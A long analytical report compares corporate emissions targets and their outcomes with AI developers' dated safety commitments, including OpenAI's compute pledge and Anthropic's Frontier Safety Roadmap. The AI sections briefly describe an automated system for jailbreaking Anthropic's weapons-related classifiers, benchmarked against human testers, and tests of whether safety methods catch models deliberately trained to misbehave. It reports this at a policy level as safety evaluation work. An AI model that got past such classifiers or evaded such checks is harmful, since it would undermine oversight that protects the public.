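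The point about accuracy has some force, because Frostwick's scope 3 figure depends on a guess about how long people will keep their refrigerators and how clean their electricity will be. But Frostwick designs the refrigerators, so it is partly responsible for those emissions. An American company with the same emissions and enough revenue to fall under SB 253 must now report 100,000 tonnes but doesn't have to report the other 900,000.

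The court thinks SB 261 probably fails too, because it makes companies predict the future and give opinions about how climate change should affect their business. A similar objection might threaten any American law that required the UN group's transition plans, since much of a plan describes what a company expects to do and what might stop it.

The court also rejected California's argument that it needed the laws to prevent misleading claims. The state had cited companies that advertised their concern for the environment while lobbying against climate legislation, but the judges said this was not inherently misleading. The UN group, in its rule on lobbying, had treated the same behaviour as incompatible with a sound net-zero pledge.

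The ruling decides only which arguments are likely to succeed, and both sides can still make their case at trial. The challengers and the state had until about 23 November to ask for a rehearing, and the Supreme Court could also take up the case. The district court must still decide whether SB 253 can remain in force without its scope 3 requirement. If it can't, California will probably also lose the power to enforce scope 1 and 2 reporting, after only one round of reports.

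## Did interim targets cut emissions, and what happened when they were missed?

Companies with emissions targets have usually cut their emissions. It is harder to tell whether the targets caused the cuts, because many of these companies would have cut emissions anyway.

*Firm Commitments* (Bolton and Kacperczyk, 2025) studied companies worldwide that had promised to cut their emissions by a certain date. An earlier draft used CDP data on about 2,000 companies from 2011 to 2019 and SBTi data on 455, according to Luohan Academy's *Do Corporate Climate Commitments have an Impact on Firm Emissions*. Many corporate promises look more like interim targets than 2050 pledges. *Decarbonization Commitments* (Kacperczyk, 2025) reports that nearly half of corporate promises fell due in less than eight years and only 9% had a target date of 2050 or later.

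Bolton and Kacperczyk found that companies reduced their emissions after committing to cut them, but that this had little effect on total corporate emissions. If companies responsible for a tenth of all corporate emissions sign up and cut theirs by a fifth, the total falls by 2%. The companies that committed tended to have lower emissions already, as did those that made the most ambitious promises. Bolton and Kacperczyk conclude that the campaigns for commitments succeeded in "drawing the willing" and met more resistance from the companies that most needed to cut.

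### Why companies that expect to cut are the ones that sign

Suppose the power company that supplies Frostwick, the refrigerator maker, is about to close a coal plant. Frostwick's scope 1 and 2 emissions will fall from 100,000 tonnes to 75,000 by 2030 even if its managers do nothing. Its SBTi target for that year is 72,800 tonnes, so it needs to cut only another 2,200 tonnes, but it will get good publicity for the full 27,200-tonne reduction.

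A rival of the same size buys its power from a grid that will keep burning coal. To meet the same target, it would have to cut all 27,200 tonnes itself, so it doesn't sign. In 2030 an analyst sees that the company with a target cut its emissions by 27% and the company without one cut nothing. The analyst might credit the target with the whole difference, although the target accounts for at most 2,200 tonnes of it.

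There is good evidence that this sort of selection happens. Sun, Jia and Oliva (2025), in *The Impact of Carbon Targets on Firms' Carbon Performance*, cite earlier research that found companies with a record of setting and meeting ambitious targets were more likely to join the SBTi. They also cite a finding that companies had met many SBTi targets within the year of approval. Those companies had probably done most of the work before approval.

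*Corporate Net Zero Targets* (Dietz and Hastreiter, 2026) found something similar for long-term pledges. Companies tended to adopt more demanding climate practices shortly before they announced a net-zero target, such as planning for different climate scenarios or charging their own departments for their carbon emissions, so the announcement partly made public a change already under way.

Simple comparisons between companies can make targets look worse than they are, as well as better. *Voluntary Corporate Emission Targets in a Patchwork Policy Landscape* (Aldy, Toffel and colleagues, 2026) describes two otherwise identical companies, one of which pays a government carbon price while the other has a voluntary target. Both cut emissions by the same amount. A researcher who ignored the carbon price would conclude that the target had achieved nothing, although it had cut emissions as much as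 the price had.

### Comparing signers with similar companies

Researchers try to deal with this by matching each company that adopts a target with one that hasn't but is similar in size, industry and emissions, and then comparing how the two groups' emissions change. If the companies with targets cut by 12% and their matches cut by 9%, the estimated effect of the targets is 3 percentage points. Matching removes differences that researchers can measure, but it wouldn't account for Frostwick's coal plant unless they had data on the power company's plans.

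Sun and colleagues used this method on more than 700 companies and found no significant overall effect from SBTi targets, though a small group of early adopters improved after four or five years. In some versions of the analysis, the cleanest fifth or quarter of companies cut emissions faster after adopting a target, but the dirtiest companies showed no improvement. Most companies with targets had adopted them only in 2020 or 2021, so the study may have been too early to detect slower changes.

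Dietz and Hastreiter tested long-term net-zero pledges on a matched sample of 960 large companies, mostly in high-emitting industries. They found no statistically significant change in emissions in the years after a pledge. Their estimates generally pointed towards a cut, but the margins of error were wide enough to include no effect. The exception was companies that pledged in 2020, whose emissions fell significantly compared with those of similar companies.

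The 2020 group may have done better because it had more time, or because the first companies to pledge were more serious than those that joined once pledges were common. The data are not yet enough to separate these explanations. If companies that pledged in 2022 have made similar cuts by 2026, the 2020 group's extra time probably explains the difference.

Other studies are more favourable:

- Schüder et al. matched 3,113 listed companies in Europe, North America and Asia and followed them for up to four years after they joined the SBTi. Members improved on scope 1 emissions and on one measure of scope 2, but not on another measure of scope 2 or on scope 3.
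- Coqueret, Giroux and Qiu (2026), in *The anatomy of decarbonizing firms*, used a global set of companies and identified SBTi targets as a significant catalyst for cuts. They present their evidence as causal.
- Bauer, Huber and colleagues (2024), in *Corporate Green Pledges*, collected pledges by American companies from news articles. Emissions fell by a sizeable amount after a pledge, with the strongest effects mostly in dirty industries.

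Bauer and colleagues also found that companies that made pledges were larger and more polluting than other companies, which is close to the opposite of Bolton and Kacperczyk's result. Part of the explanation may be that journalists are more likely to report a pledge from a big polluter than one from a small software firm. The two studies also cover different countries.

Aldy and colleagues followed 257 American plants in industries such as steel, cement and oil refining from 2011 to 2023. Tracking individual plants avoids one problem with company totals, which can fall when a company sells a dirty plant even if the plant runs as before under its new owner. Adopting a target was associated with 0.2% lower emissions at the company's plants, with a margin of error from about a 7% cut to about a 7% rise. They offer the result only as an illustration. It is too imprecise to rule out a useful effect,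 but it makes a very large one unlikely at these plants.

The database of targets that researchers use most often, CDP's, also has gaps. Aldy and colleagues built their own from companies' public reports. Of the large American companies that disclosed targets in 2023, 58% appeared only in the new database. Treating those companies as having no target would understate any effect of targets on emissions.

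Together, the studies are consistent with a modest cut in the emissions companies control most directly, concentrated among companies that signed early or were already doing well. The evidence on scope 3 emissions is much less encouraging.

The best test of interim targets would compare companies that have both a 2050 pledge and an interim target with companies that have only the pledge. That would be difficult now, because more than 85% of large American companies with long-term net-zero targets also have near-term ones, and the few that don't are probably unusual in other ways.

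### Cuts that exist only on paper

Schüder et al. got different results for scope 2 depending on how companies counted the emissions from their electricity. Under the location-based method, a company uses the average emissions of the grid that supplies it. Under the market-based method, it can count electricity as clean by buying renewable energy certificates to cover that electricity.

A power producer receives one certificate for each megawatt-hour of renewable electricity it supplies to the grid, and can sell the certificate separately from the power. Suppose Frostwick's electricity causes 60,000 tonnes of emissions a year. If Frostwick buys certificates for half of that electricity, its market-based figure drops to 30,000 tonnes. Its location-based figure stays at 60,000 tonnes because its factory still draws the same power from the grid.

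Buying renewable energy certificates could still reduce emissions if the money led someone to build a wind farm. According to a Royal Society of Canada account of the research, it usually doesn't, because certificate prices are too low and uncertain to influence investment. A company on a coal-heavy European grid can buy cheap certificates from a Norwegian hydroelectric dam that has been running for decades, and the dam will produce the same amount of electricity whether or not the company buys them.

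In a 2022 paper in *Nature Climate Change*, Bjørn and three colleagues examined 115 companies with SBTi-approved targets between 2015 and 2019. According to Scimex's *Renewable energy certificates might be inflating emissions drops*, the companies reported a 31% cut in emissions from purchased energy, but about two-thirds of it came from certificates that were unlikely to have reduced emissions. The real cut was closer to 10%. For Frostwick, that would mean reporting a cut of 18,600 tonnes and achieving about 6,000.

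The Greenhouse Gas Management Institute's *Companies' Climate Goals in Jeopardy from Flawed Energy Credits* also projects that 42% of the companies' promised scope 2 cuts would not be real if the accounting rules stayed the same. The rules allowed the companies to use certificates, and an outside body had approved their targets, so they weren't necessarily cheating. An assurer who checked Frostwick's accounts would find that it had bought the certificates, and so might approve a figure three times too large.

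The SBTi's new standard deals with part of this. A company can claim an emissions cut only if the cut appears in its physical inventory, which doesn't include certificates. Certificates can still count towards a scope 2 target, but they must generally come from plants no more than 15 years old on the same power system, which excludes most of the old Norwegian dams.

Hans and Mooldijk regret that the SBTi dropped a draft rule requiring large electricity users to start matching their consumption with clean power hour by hour. Under the annual matching that remains, a factory that runs all night can cover its electricity with certificates from solar panels, which produce nothing after sunset. The SBTi made hourly matching optional, but large users must report how much of it they do.

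### How 1,041 targets for 2020 ended

Many companies set emissions targets for 2020, so researchers can now study the results. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, collected these targets from companies' reports to CDP. They kept only targets that ran for more than three years and covered more than 80% of a company's scope 1 or scope 2 emissions. The average target was a cut of about 24%.

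This left 1,041 companies, whose scope 1 emissions in 2020 came to 2.5 billion tonnes, or about 5% of the world's total.

| Outcome | Companies | Share | Issued a press release about the outcome | Appeared in the news for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met the target | 633 | 60.8% | 12 | 48 |
| Missed it | 88 | 8.5% | 0 | 3 |
| Stopped reporting on it | 320 | 30.7% | 0 | 0 |

The 320 companies in the last row were still reporting to CDP, but they had stopped mentioning their targets before anyone could learn the results. For example, when 2020 arrived, the Finnish airline Finnair didn't mention its target for that year in its financial statements, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). Instead, it had announced new targets to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and reach net zero by 2045.

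Some of the 320 companies had replaced their targets with harder ones for a later year. As a group, the 320 cut their emissions by about as much as the companies that met their targets, but they were more likely to have been behind schedule in earlier years. Jiang and colleagues could work out the result for those with absolute targets, and 63% of them would have missed. If the same share applied to all 320, about 290 of the 1,041 companies missed their targets, or 28% instead of 8.5%. This is a rough estimate because companies with intensity targets may have done better or worse.

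The pandemic explains little of this, because only 15% of the disappearances happened in 2020. Overambition doesn't seem to explain the misses either, as the missed targets were no harder than the others.

The 61% success rate also calls for caution, because companies reported their own results and meeting a target doesn't show that the target caused the cut. The count of admitted failures can be misleading too. Only two energy companies reported missing a target, but about 39% of the energy companies in the sample stopped reporting on theirs, the highest share of any industry.

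### How investors and the press reacted

Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that missed their targets. Only a third of those reports acknowledged the failure, and just 16 used explicit words such as "failed" or "missed".

The share prices of companies that missed their targets did not change significantly in the three days around the release of the results. Over the following year, these companies did not face significantly more environmental proposals from shareholders, worse press or lower environmental ratings than companies that met their targets. However, one rating agency, MSCI, gave lower scores to companies that missed easy targets. The sample included only 88 admitted failures, which is probably enough to detect a large penalty but may be too few to detect a small one.

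Announcing the targets brought companies more favourable press coverage and higher environmental ratings. Because missing a target did a company very little harm, it could benefit from announcing one even if it didn't meet it.

The three companies whose missed targets reached the news were FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear. For FedEx and Kraft Heinz, the headline mentioned the missed target. Over roughly the next two weeks, FedEx's shares did about 4% worse than expected and Kraft Heinz's nearly 6% worse, and both companies faced environmental proposals from shareholders the following year. These cases suggest that investors may care about a missed target when they hear about it, but two companies are too few to prove this, and share prices move for many reasons.

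All three companies had admitted the failure in their own reports, and journalists seem to have found it there. FedEx gave other companies useful information by explaining that a shortage of sustainable aviation fuel had held it back, but it got critical headlines, while the 320 companies that stopped reporting on their targets got none. This gives companies a bad incentive to keep quiet about missed targets.

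Disclosure laws didn't obviously keep companies reporting on their targets. In countries that required environmental reporting, 34% of the companies had stopped, compared with 22% elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under more pressure may find it less damaging to drop a target than to miss it. Alternatively, companies in countries without such laws may claim successes they haven't earned. A law can also require a company to publish its emissions without requiring it to say what happened to its target.

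Jiang and colleagues recommend that companies announce their results on set dates, as they do with earnings, and that an outside body track targets that disappear. Announcing results on set dates would take little effort. Journalists know when a company will report its profits, but they would have had to search hundreds of CDP questionnaires to notice that Finnair had dropped a target.

### Targets that companies revise before they fall due

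A company can also avoid missing a target by changing it beforehand. In Aldy and colleagues' database, 83% of the American companies that had set an emissions target had revised at least one before its target year. About 42% of the revisions weakened the target, 15% strengthened it, and the rest left its ambition unchanged.

The electricity company Xcel Energy missed two targets in a row, first to cut its emissions intensity by 7% by 2012 and then to cut its total emissions by 23% by 2017, according to Aldy and colleagues, who checked its emissions against data from its power plants. In 2018 it promised an 80% cut by 2030. The earlier misses could suggest that this promise was bluster, but wind and solar power had become much cheaper, so it could also reflect real progress.

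Some companies have been open about changes. PepsiCo announced in 2025 that it was moving its net-zero date from 2040 to 2050, and Walmart said it would probably miss its 2025 target. More such admissions are likely, because 84% of S&P 500 companies disclosed a climate target in 2025, and Jones (2026) judges in *Emission Impossible* that many of those targets are at risk.

### Removed commitments and a disbanded alliance

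In 2024 the SBTi marked a batch of net-zero commitments as "removed" on its public dashboard, including those of Microsoft, Unilever and Walmart. Each company had promised to submit a net-zero target for approval within 24 months and hadn't done so. The removals did not depend on whether the companies' emissions were falling, and near-term targets that the SBTi had already approved stayed in force.

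A company might miss the deadline because it had lost interest or because it had concluded that it couldn't honestly promise to cut its scope 3 emissions by 90%. The dashboard showed both cases in much the same way. Even so, the SBTi set a deadline, checked whether companies had met it, and published the names of those that hadn't, which nobody had done for the 2020 targets.

The UN-backed Net-Zero Banking Alliance shows that members can leave a voluntary scheme when they find it inconvenient. Its member banks promised to align their lending with net zero by 2050 and to set interim targets for 2030 or sooner. The largest American banks left around the start of 2025, amid political attacks on climate alliances, and the group shut down that October.

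The closure didn't cancel individual banks' targets, and banks can still publish their progress. But they no longer have shared rules or an organisation that can ask why a bank has dropped its target. An alliance has little power over members that already want to leave if its only penalty is expulsion.

### What the SBTi now requires after a miss

Version 2.0 of the SBTi's *Corporate Net-Zero Standard* (2026) checks companies' results as well as their targets. Suppose Frostwick uses it to set a target to cut its scope 1 emissions from 40,000 tonnes to 32,000 by 2030. Every year, Frostwick must publish a report that covers its progress on each target separately, describes what it has done, names any serious barriers and explains how it is dealing with them. If Frostwick wants to replace a gas boiler with an electric one but the grid operator won't connect it until 2032, it must report the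 delay.

At the end of the five years, Frostwick must compare its emissions with its base-year emissions and explain what held it back. An independent assurer must check the data and provide at least "limited" assurance, which means looking for signs that something is wrong but doing less testing than in a full audit. A validation body recognised by the SBTi then assesses whether Frostwick has followed the rules. Frostwick must agree to let the SBTi publish the relevant results on its dashboard within six months.

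These rules would make it much harder to drop a target silently, as Finnair did. Their weak point is that the SBTi checks compliance with the annual reporting rule only at the end-of-cycle assessment. A company that published a poor report in the first year might not hear about it from a validator for another four or five years, and until then it would be up to investors, journalists and campaigners to notice the problem.

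If Frostwick reaches only 36,000 tonnes by 2030, half of the cut it promised, it has missed its target. The grid operator's delay doesn't change that, although Frostwick can mention the delay when describing its progress. The SBTi recommends that a company in this position buy carbon removals, but doesn't let it count them towards the target.

Under the best-efforts basis, Frostwick can still set a new target for 2035 if it shows that it used the means within its control or influence and took credible action against the barriers. Its next target will start from 36,000 tonnes, and this reset will affect total emissions as resetting always does.

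### The case for tolerating a miss, and the case against

Defenders of the best-efforts basis can point to the 2020 targets. Companies that missed them had little to fear if they kept quiet and rather more to fear if they admitted it. Expelling every company that missed would strengthen that incentive to hide bad news, whereas a scheme that tolerates honest misses but requires companies to report them weakens it and gives outsiders more information. If Frostwick and fifty other companies all report that they are waiting for a grid connection, a government can see that grid connections are the problem.

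Companies also depend on other people's decisions. If the SBTi expelled Frostwick because a government had delayed a wind farm, the company would lose its reason to publish annual reports, and its emissions wouldn't fall any faster.

The first objection is that a company has too much influence over the judgment of how hard it tried. Frostwick knows far more about its boilers and budget than any validator does, and it writes the first account of what went wrong. Few companies would report that the main barrier was their own reluctance to spend money.

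The standard's wording also leaves room for argument. Companies must use all "available levers", but it is unclear how much cost they must accept. Frostwick could have met its target by closing a profitable production line or scrapping a boiler with ten years of life left. If such measures count as available levers, few companies that miss a target will have made their best efforts, but almost all will have if they can dismiss any lever as too expensive. Validators therefore have to judge which costs are reasonable, and they will find it hard to tell a company that it should have spent another €20 million.

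Some companies already write such conditions into their targets. Constellation Energy promises that its electricity will be entirely carbon-free by 2040 "subject to policy support and technology advancements". That is candid, but the company could probably blame almost any failure on policy or technology.

A company can still fail a target under the new rules, and critics go too far if they say otherwise. Frostwick's result of 36,000 tonnes misses its target of 32,000, and anyone will be able to see that. But investors and the press have so far shown little interest in missed targets, so publishing the result may not hurt the company much by itself. If the company can also stay in the scheme, it may face little consequence beyond having to write an explanation.

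Much therefore depends on the SBTi's planned minimum progress criteria, which the standard leaves to a separate SBTi Assurance Manual. If the manual required companies to achieve half of the promised cut, Frostwick would just pass at 36,000 tonnes. If it required 80%, Frostwick would have to cut its emissions to 33,600 tonnes.

The SBTi has already written a tougher test for companies that want optional extra recognition for funding climate projects outside their own business. To qualify again after a first cycle under version 2.0, a company must have made "substantial progress" on its targets, in line with the expected path for each one. Frostwick would probably fail that test at 36,000 tonnes, but it would lose only the chance of that recognition.

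## What happened when AI developers put dates on safety commitments?

A company that promised to cut its emissions by 2020 had either done so or failed by the end of that year, even if it didn't report the result. The promises that AI developers made to the White House in 2023 had no such deadline. To judge whether the sixteen signatories had kept them, Wang and colleagues had to choose their own cutoff date, 31 December 2024, and look for evidence in what each company had published by then.

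On average, the companies met 53% of the 30 yes-or-no indicators. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. Apple scored lowest, at 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

### What the White House scores measure

Each indicator repeats a phrase from the commitments, and Wang and colleagues wrote criteria for deciding whether a company had satisfied it. For example, to earn the point for empowering its trust and safety team, a company had to name such a team and publish something indicating that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks, which only Google and Inflection did.

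Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator to judge whether the companies had kept their promises. They agreed on 76% and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. Wang and colleagues attribute the disagreements to the vague wording of the commitments and to large differences in how much detail companies published.

A zero means the researchers found no adequate proof in the company's own publications. They didn't use news reports or leaks, so a company that kept a promise in private would still have scored zero. This matters most for the security of model weights, where the average score was 17% and eleven companies scored zero. (Wang and colleagues also give this average as 22.9%, which is impossible if eleven companies scored zero and none scored more than two out of three.) Companies have a good reason to say little about security,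 since details of their defences would help thieves. But they can disclose something, since five companies did, and between them they covered all three security indicators.

Some of the scores are too generous. Companies averaged 92% for helping users recognise AI-generated sound and images, the highest average for any of the eight commitments. But half the companies don't make models that produce sound or images, and they mostly got these points automatically. Companies could also earn a point for one helpful step while doing something else that worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child protection organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation.

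The scores also don't show what the companies would have done without signing. All sixteen published information about what their models can do, which they would presumably have advertised anyway, but none got the point for helping citizens understand the technology. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69% and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better. Researchers who study emissions targets face the same problem with companies that join early.

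### The Seoul deadline

One part of the Seoul commitments of May 2024 was easier to check, because the safety frameworks were due by the French summit in February 2025. Anthropic had already published one in September 2023, so it did not need to write a new one to meet the deadline.

METR counted twelve companies with frameworks in December 2025, ten months after the summit. Writing for the research organisation GovAI in 2026, Williams and Freund gave the same total in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review of Anthropic's framework. Sixteen companies originally signed at Seoul, so at least four of them still had no framework that METR counted, and more if any of the twelve were not original signatories.

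The deadline also didn't ensure that a framework was any good. Some of the frameworks METR counted had no capability thresholds or no conditions for halting development, although the Seoul commitments called for risk thresholds and a promise to stop. A company might define a risk threshold without referring to capabilities, for instance by the number of people a model could harm, so these gaps don't prove that it broke its promise. But a few general pages would meet the deadline as well as a detailed policy would. The SBTi at least compares an emissions target with a published standard before approving it.

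The frameworks have still had more influence than this record suggests. Williams and Freund point out that the frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Climate rules developed in much the same way. Volunteers tried out a practice before governments wrote it into law, a process Thomas Hale calls a conveyor belt.

### OpenAI's 20%

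In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over the next four years. The promise had a quantity, a starting date and an end date in 2027, which made it more like an emissions target than most other AI safety promises.

OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing hardware it had in 2023, so the team's share could shrink as the total grew. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units that year, set aside 20 for four years, and doubled its total every year. By the fourth year it would have had 800 units, and the team's 20 would have been 2.5% of the total. OpenAI would have kept its promise, but people who remembered only the headline might have expected the team to have 160 units. Outsiders couldn't have checked either figure, because OpenAI didn't publish the starting amount.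 It also didn't say how much the team should get each year.

The team's two leaders left in May 2024, less than a year after the announcement, and OpenAI disbanded the team. One of them, Jan Leike, said the team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never come close to receiving the promised share. OpenAI could have replied that it still had three years left, and Latimer could have said the same in 2035. An interim target for the first year would have made it clear whether each company was on track.

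### A record of dated goals at Anthropic

Early versions of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, required the company to evaluate its models for dangerous abilities every three months. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished its latest evaluations three days late (Anthropic, 2026). It said the delay had led to better evaluations, and it lengthened the interval to six months.

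A three-day delay hardly matters, and outsiders would probably never have known about it if Anthropic hadn't admitted it. But the company also responded to the missed deadline by doubling the interval to six months. The longer interval may well be better, because rushed tests can miss what a model is able to do, but only Anthropic, which had missed the deadline, was in a position to judge that.

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, introduced in February 2026, has many more dates. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls the roadmap's goals "ambitious, yet achievable" and "not hard commitments". The company promises to grade its progress publicly. Anthropic (2026) lists the current goals with a dated log of changes, and Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) preserves the wording of the old ones. The table combines the two sources, up to the log's entries for 19 October 2026.

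| Goal | First target date | Changes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose and begin ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | None | On 2 April Anthropic announced that it had begun two |
| Write an internal report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | None | Finished on 29 March; Anthropic set no follow-on goal |
| Complete the first phase of a highly secure research environment | 15 May 2026 | Anthropic moved the date to 30 September | "Broadly achieved", without matching physical security |
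| Build a prototype that ties a model's outputs to its weights | 30 September 2026 | Anthropic changed the project's name | Finished on time |
| Publish policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | None | On 8 July Anthropic declared the goal met |
| Uphold Claude's constitution | 1 October 2026 | Anthropic reworded one promise in July | Anthropic retired the goal on 19 October, with parts unmet |
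| Outdo outside testers at breaking the company's own safeguards | 1 January 2027 | None | Finished on 6 October 2026 |
| Automate investigations of attacks | 1 January 2027 | None | Open |
| Monitor all critical AI development | 1 January 2027 | None | Open |
| Improve security across the company | 1 July 2027 | Anthropic added two areas in October | Open |
| Propose how governments can support embedded evaluators | 15 December 2026 | New in October | Open |
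| Propose ways to target the pace of AI development | 15 January 2027 | New in October | Open |

Anthropic has closed seven goals and says it achieved six of them, at least broadly. That is a higher rate than the 61% of companies that reported meeting their 2020 emissions targets, but the goals weren't equally hard. The two due on 1 April required only an internal report and a start on at least one project, and Anthropic had said it was highly confident of meeting both.

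Anthropic helped readers by saying that it had only moderate confidence in meeting some of its harder goals, one of which it met nearly three months early. Companies that promise to cut their emissions by 42% seldom say how likely they are to succeed, so readers can't tell which promises are likely to be kept.

### The goal with a test attached

Anthropic uses separate AI filters, called classifiers, to stop people from using its models to make biological or chemical weapons. It pays outsiders who find jailbreaks, which are ways to get past these filters. In February 2026 it set a goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all those outsiders combined, and said it would write a report comparing its findings with theirs.

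Anthropic then built an automated system and tried it on eight questions that the company had also given to outside testers between April and September. It tried each question on three generations of the classifiers, for a total of 24 comparisons. According to Anthropic, the system beat the best human attempt in 23 comparisons and tied in the other. The system took one or two days, while the human testers had needed weeks or months.

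This is the most convincing result on the roadmap, because Anthropic said in advance what it would compare the system with and how. Some doubt remains because the goal was to match the testers' collective ability, while the published result compares the system with the best human submission each time. If the testers had found forty different ways past a filter and the system had found five better ones, the system would have won this comparison despite missing many of the filter's weaknesses. Anthropic judges the system's findings to be more substantial in aggregate too, but it has not yet published the more detailed account it promised.

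### Goals that Anthropic delayed or dropped

The data retention report covered how long Anthropic should keep records of how customers use its models. Some customers pay for a service that keeps no records, which protects their secrets but makes misuse harder to detect. Anthropic finished the report three days early. It had promised that within six weeks it would set a new goal or announce that it wasn't doing so, and it announced that it wasn't.

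Anthropic kept that promise, though the public can't read the report it finished. It said it had started a major project on data retention and didn't need another public date, because other internal processes would put enough pressure on its staff. That may be true, but without a public date, outsiders can't tell whether the work is late.

The security project is harder to judge. Anthropic wanted to find out how its researchers would work under extreme security, with isolated computer networks and strict physical controls. The first phase was due on 15 May. Ten days earlier, the company postponed it by four and a half months to put the staff and resources into improving its ordinary security. It also said it had come to doubt that isolated networks were practical within the next year or two.

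Anthropic reported in October that it had built prototypes and listed the controls it would need, but had not focused on physical security to match. Whether this counts as success depends on whether it is judged against the first phase or the whole project. The first phase called for an inventory of what the environment would need and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines. Anthropic made the inventory and also built prototypes to test how much they would reduce productivity. But the description of the whole project also included physical controls, which were largely missing. "Broadly achieved" is a fair description of this, but it is vague enough that a company could use it for many other results.

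The goal that went worst concerned Claude's constitution, a document in which Anthropic explains how it wants its AI model, Claude, to behave. The company promised to keep the public version up to date, check a sample of its training data against the constitution, and assess whether its models behaved accordingly. It also promised to test its own arguments for the models' safety thoroughly, probably by checking whether its methods could catch models it had deliberately trained to misbehave.

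In July Anthropic reworded the first of these promises, which was to update the public constitution within 90 days of a relevant internal change. The 90 days now run from when it deploys a model trained on the new version. If Anthropic changed the document on 1 January and first deployed a model trained on it on 1 June, a plain reading of the old wording would require it to publish the new text by 1 April, while the new wording would give it until 30 August. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, and it does make the start of the period easier to identify, but it can also delay publication by months.

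The goal was due on 1 October, and Anthropic retired it on 19 October. The company said it had kept the constitution current and made interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, an important part of its assessments. But it hadn't tested its safety arguments as extensively as it had intended. It had also stopped routinely checking samples of training data against the constitution, because the checks found nothing that its existing reviews had missed.

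In February, Anthropic had moderate confidence in the interpretability work and high confidence in the rest of the assessments, including the testing of its safety arguments. The interpretability work succeeded, but the testing fell short.

The decision to stop the data checks seems reasonable, since a company shouldn't keep running a test that finds nothing just because it promised to. The shortfall in testing is more serious, because that testing helps show whether the other evidence about a model's safety can be trusted. Anthropic disclosed both but used one status, "retired", to cover them, so a reader who looked only at the status line wouldn't learn that the company had missed part of the goal before dropping it.

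### What the roadmap has in common with climate targets

Anthropic's roadmap does several things that climate campaigners spent years asking companies to do. Its goals fall due within months, while the people who set them are probably still in their jobs. The company also keeps old versions and publishes its reasons for changes, so anyone can find out in a few minutes that it moved one date and retired one goal. Researchers had to search through years of questionnaires to discover that 320 companies had stopped reporting on their emissions targets for 2020.

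Anthropic also says it will try to avoid making a goal less ambitious simply because it couldn't achieve it. Outsiders can't easily tell when it has weakened a goal for that reason, because a team that is falling behind on one project can always find another that deserves its time and cite that instead, perhaps truthfully. Anthropic gave a reason of this kind for delaying the security project. It may have made the right choice, but outsiders can't tell from its public log whether the project was already late.

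The SBTi has a common method for judging targets, which the roadmap lacks. If Frostwick, the refrigerator maker, promises to cut its emissions to 32,000 tonnes, a published formula shows whether that is enough. There is no comparable formula for judging whether Anthropic should have begun two security projects or ten, so another developer could publish a roadmap with twelve easy goals, achieve all of them, and appear to have a better record than Anthropic.

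No outsider grades Anthropic on the goals in its roadmap. Anthropic chooses them, decides whether it has met them and reports the result. It commissions a third-party review about once a year, but that review covers whether it followed its procedures, not whether the results were good. Its Risk Reports, some of which outsiders review, must also mention changes to the roadmap and missed goals. Its own staff may be better placed to object, because all full-time employees can read the roadmap without the redactions in the public version. Those redactions can matter because the security goal for July 2027 is to complete a "strong majority" of a list of improvements, and outsiders who can't see the full list won't be able to count how many are complete.

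Some of the goals would also be very hard to fail. By 15 January 2027, Anthropic will either publish a proposal on the pace of AI development or explain why it decided not to. This resembles the SBTi's best-efforts basis, which lets a company miss a target if it reports what stopped it. An explanation is better than silence, but a deadline to act or explain puts less pressure on a company than a deadline to act. Anthropic's chief executive later set out principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026), and the public can compare any proposal with them.

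The roadmap also has no fixed end goal. Anthropic says that its AI systems might be able to take over the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, and that it expects to have achieved most of its goals by then. Yet the company-wide security goal isn't due until July 2027. Anthropic also still lists consistent measures for upholding the constitution among the things it expects to have done by early 2027, although the roadmap no longer includes the goal that covered them.

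### The promise that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic introduced the roadmap in the same policy revision that removed a much firmer promise. It had previously presented the policy as a public promise to hold back any model that could cause a catastrophe until its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if the safeguards weren't ready. The new version dropped that language, as Williams and Freund explain.

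It also moved some demanding security standards out of the company's own plans, including a level of protection designed to stop governments from stealing model weights. Anthropic now recommends that standard for the whole industry but doesn't promise to meet it alone. The company didn't weaken any safeguards it already had, and it still promises to delay its work in some circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors and can't make a strong case that its models are safe.

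The old promise was also weaker than many people thought. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of capability without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund say the company gave the impression that the pause was binding and failed to correct it.

The result is a little like version 2.0 of the SBTi's standard, which lets a company set five-year targets without promising to reach net zero. Anthropic publishes its near-term steps and describes where it thinks the industry should end up, but doesn't promise to get there by itself. The comparison is inexact because the SBTi still uses a formula to work back from 2050 and calculate how large the first steps must be. No comparable formula connects Anthropic's goals for 2027 with the safeguards it recommends for everyone.

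### Should the goals bind the company?

Anthropic argues that a single company can't keep the risk from AI low. If it paused development to build better safeguards while its competitors carried on, it says, the least careful developers would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. This reasoning counts against promising to pause even if competitors don't, but it applies less to goals such as testing a safety argument thoroughly, which Anthropic can do whatever its competitors choose.

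A second argument applies more directly to the roadmap. Suppose a company has promised to stop work if its model crosses a certain threshold, and the test results are ambiguous. If the evaluators decide that the model has crossed it, the company may lose its place in the industry, so they will be under great pressure to decide that it hasn't. The public may then get a falsely comforting account of the risk. Missing a roadmap goal causes Anthropic only some embarrassment, so it has less reason to hide a failure.

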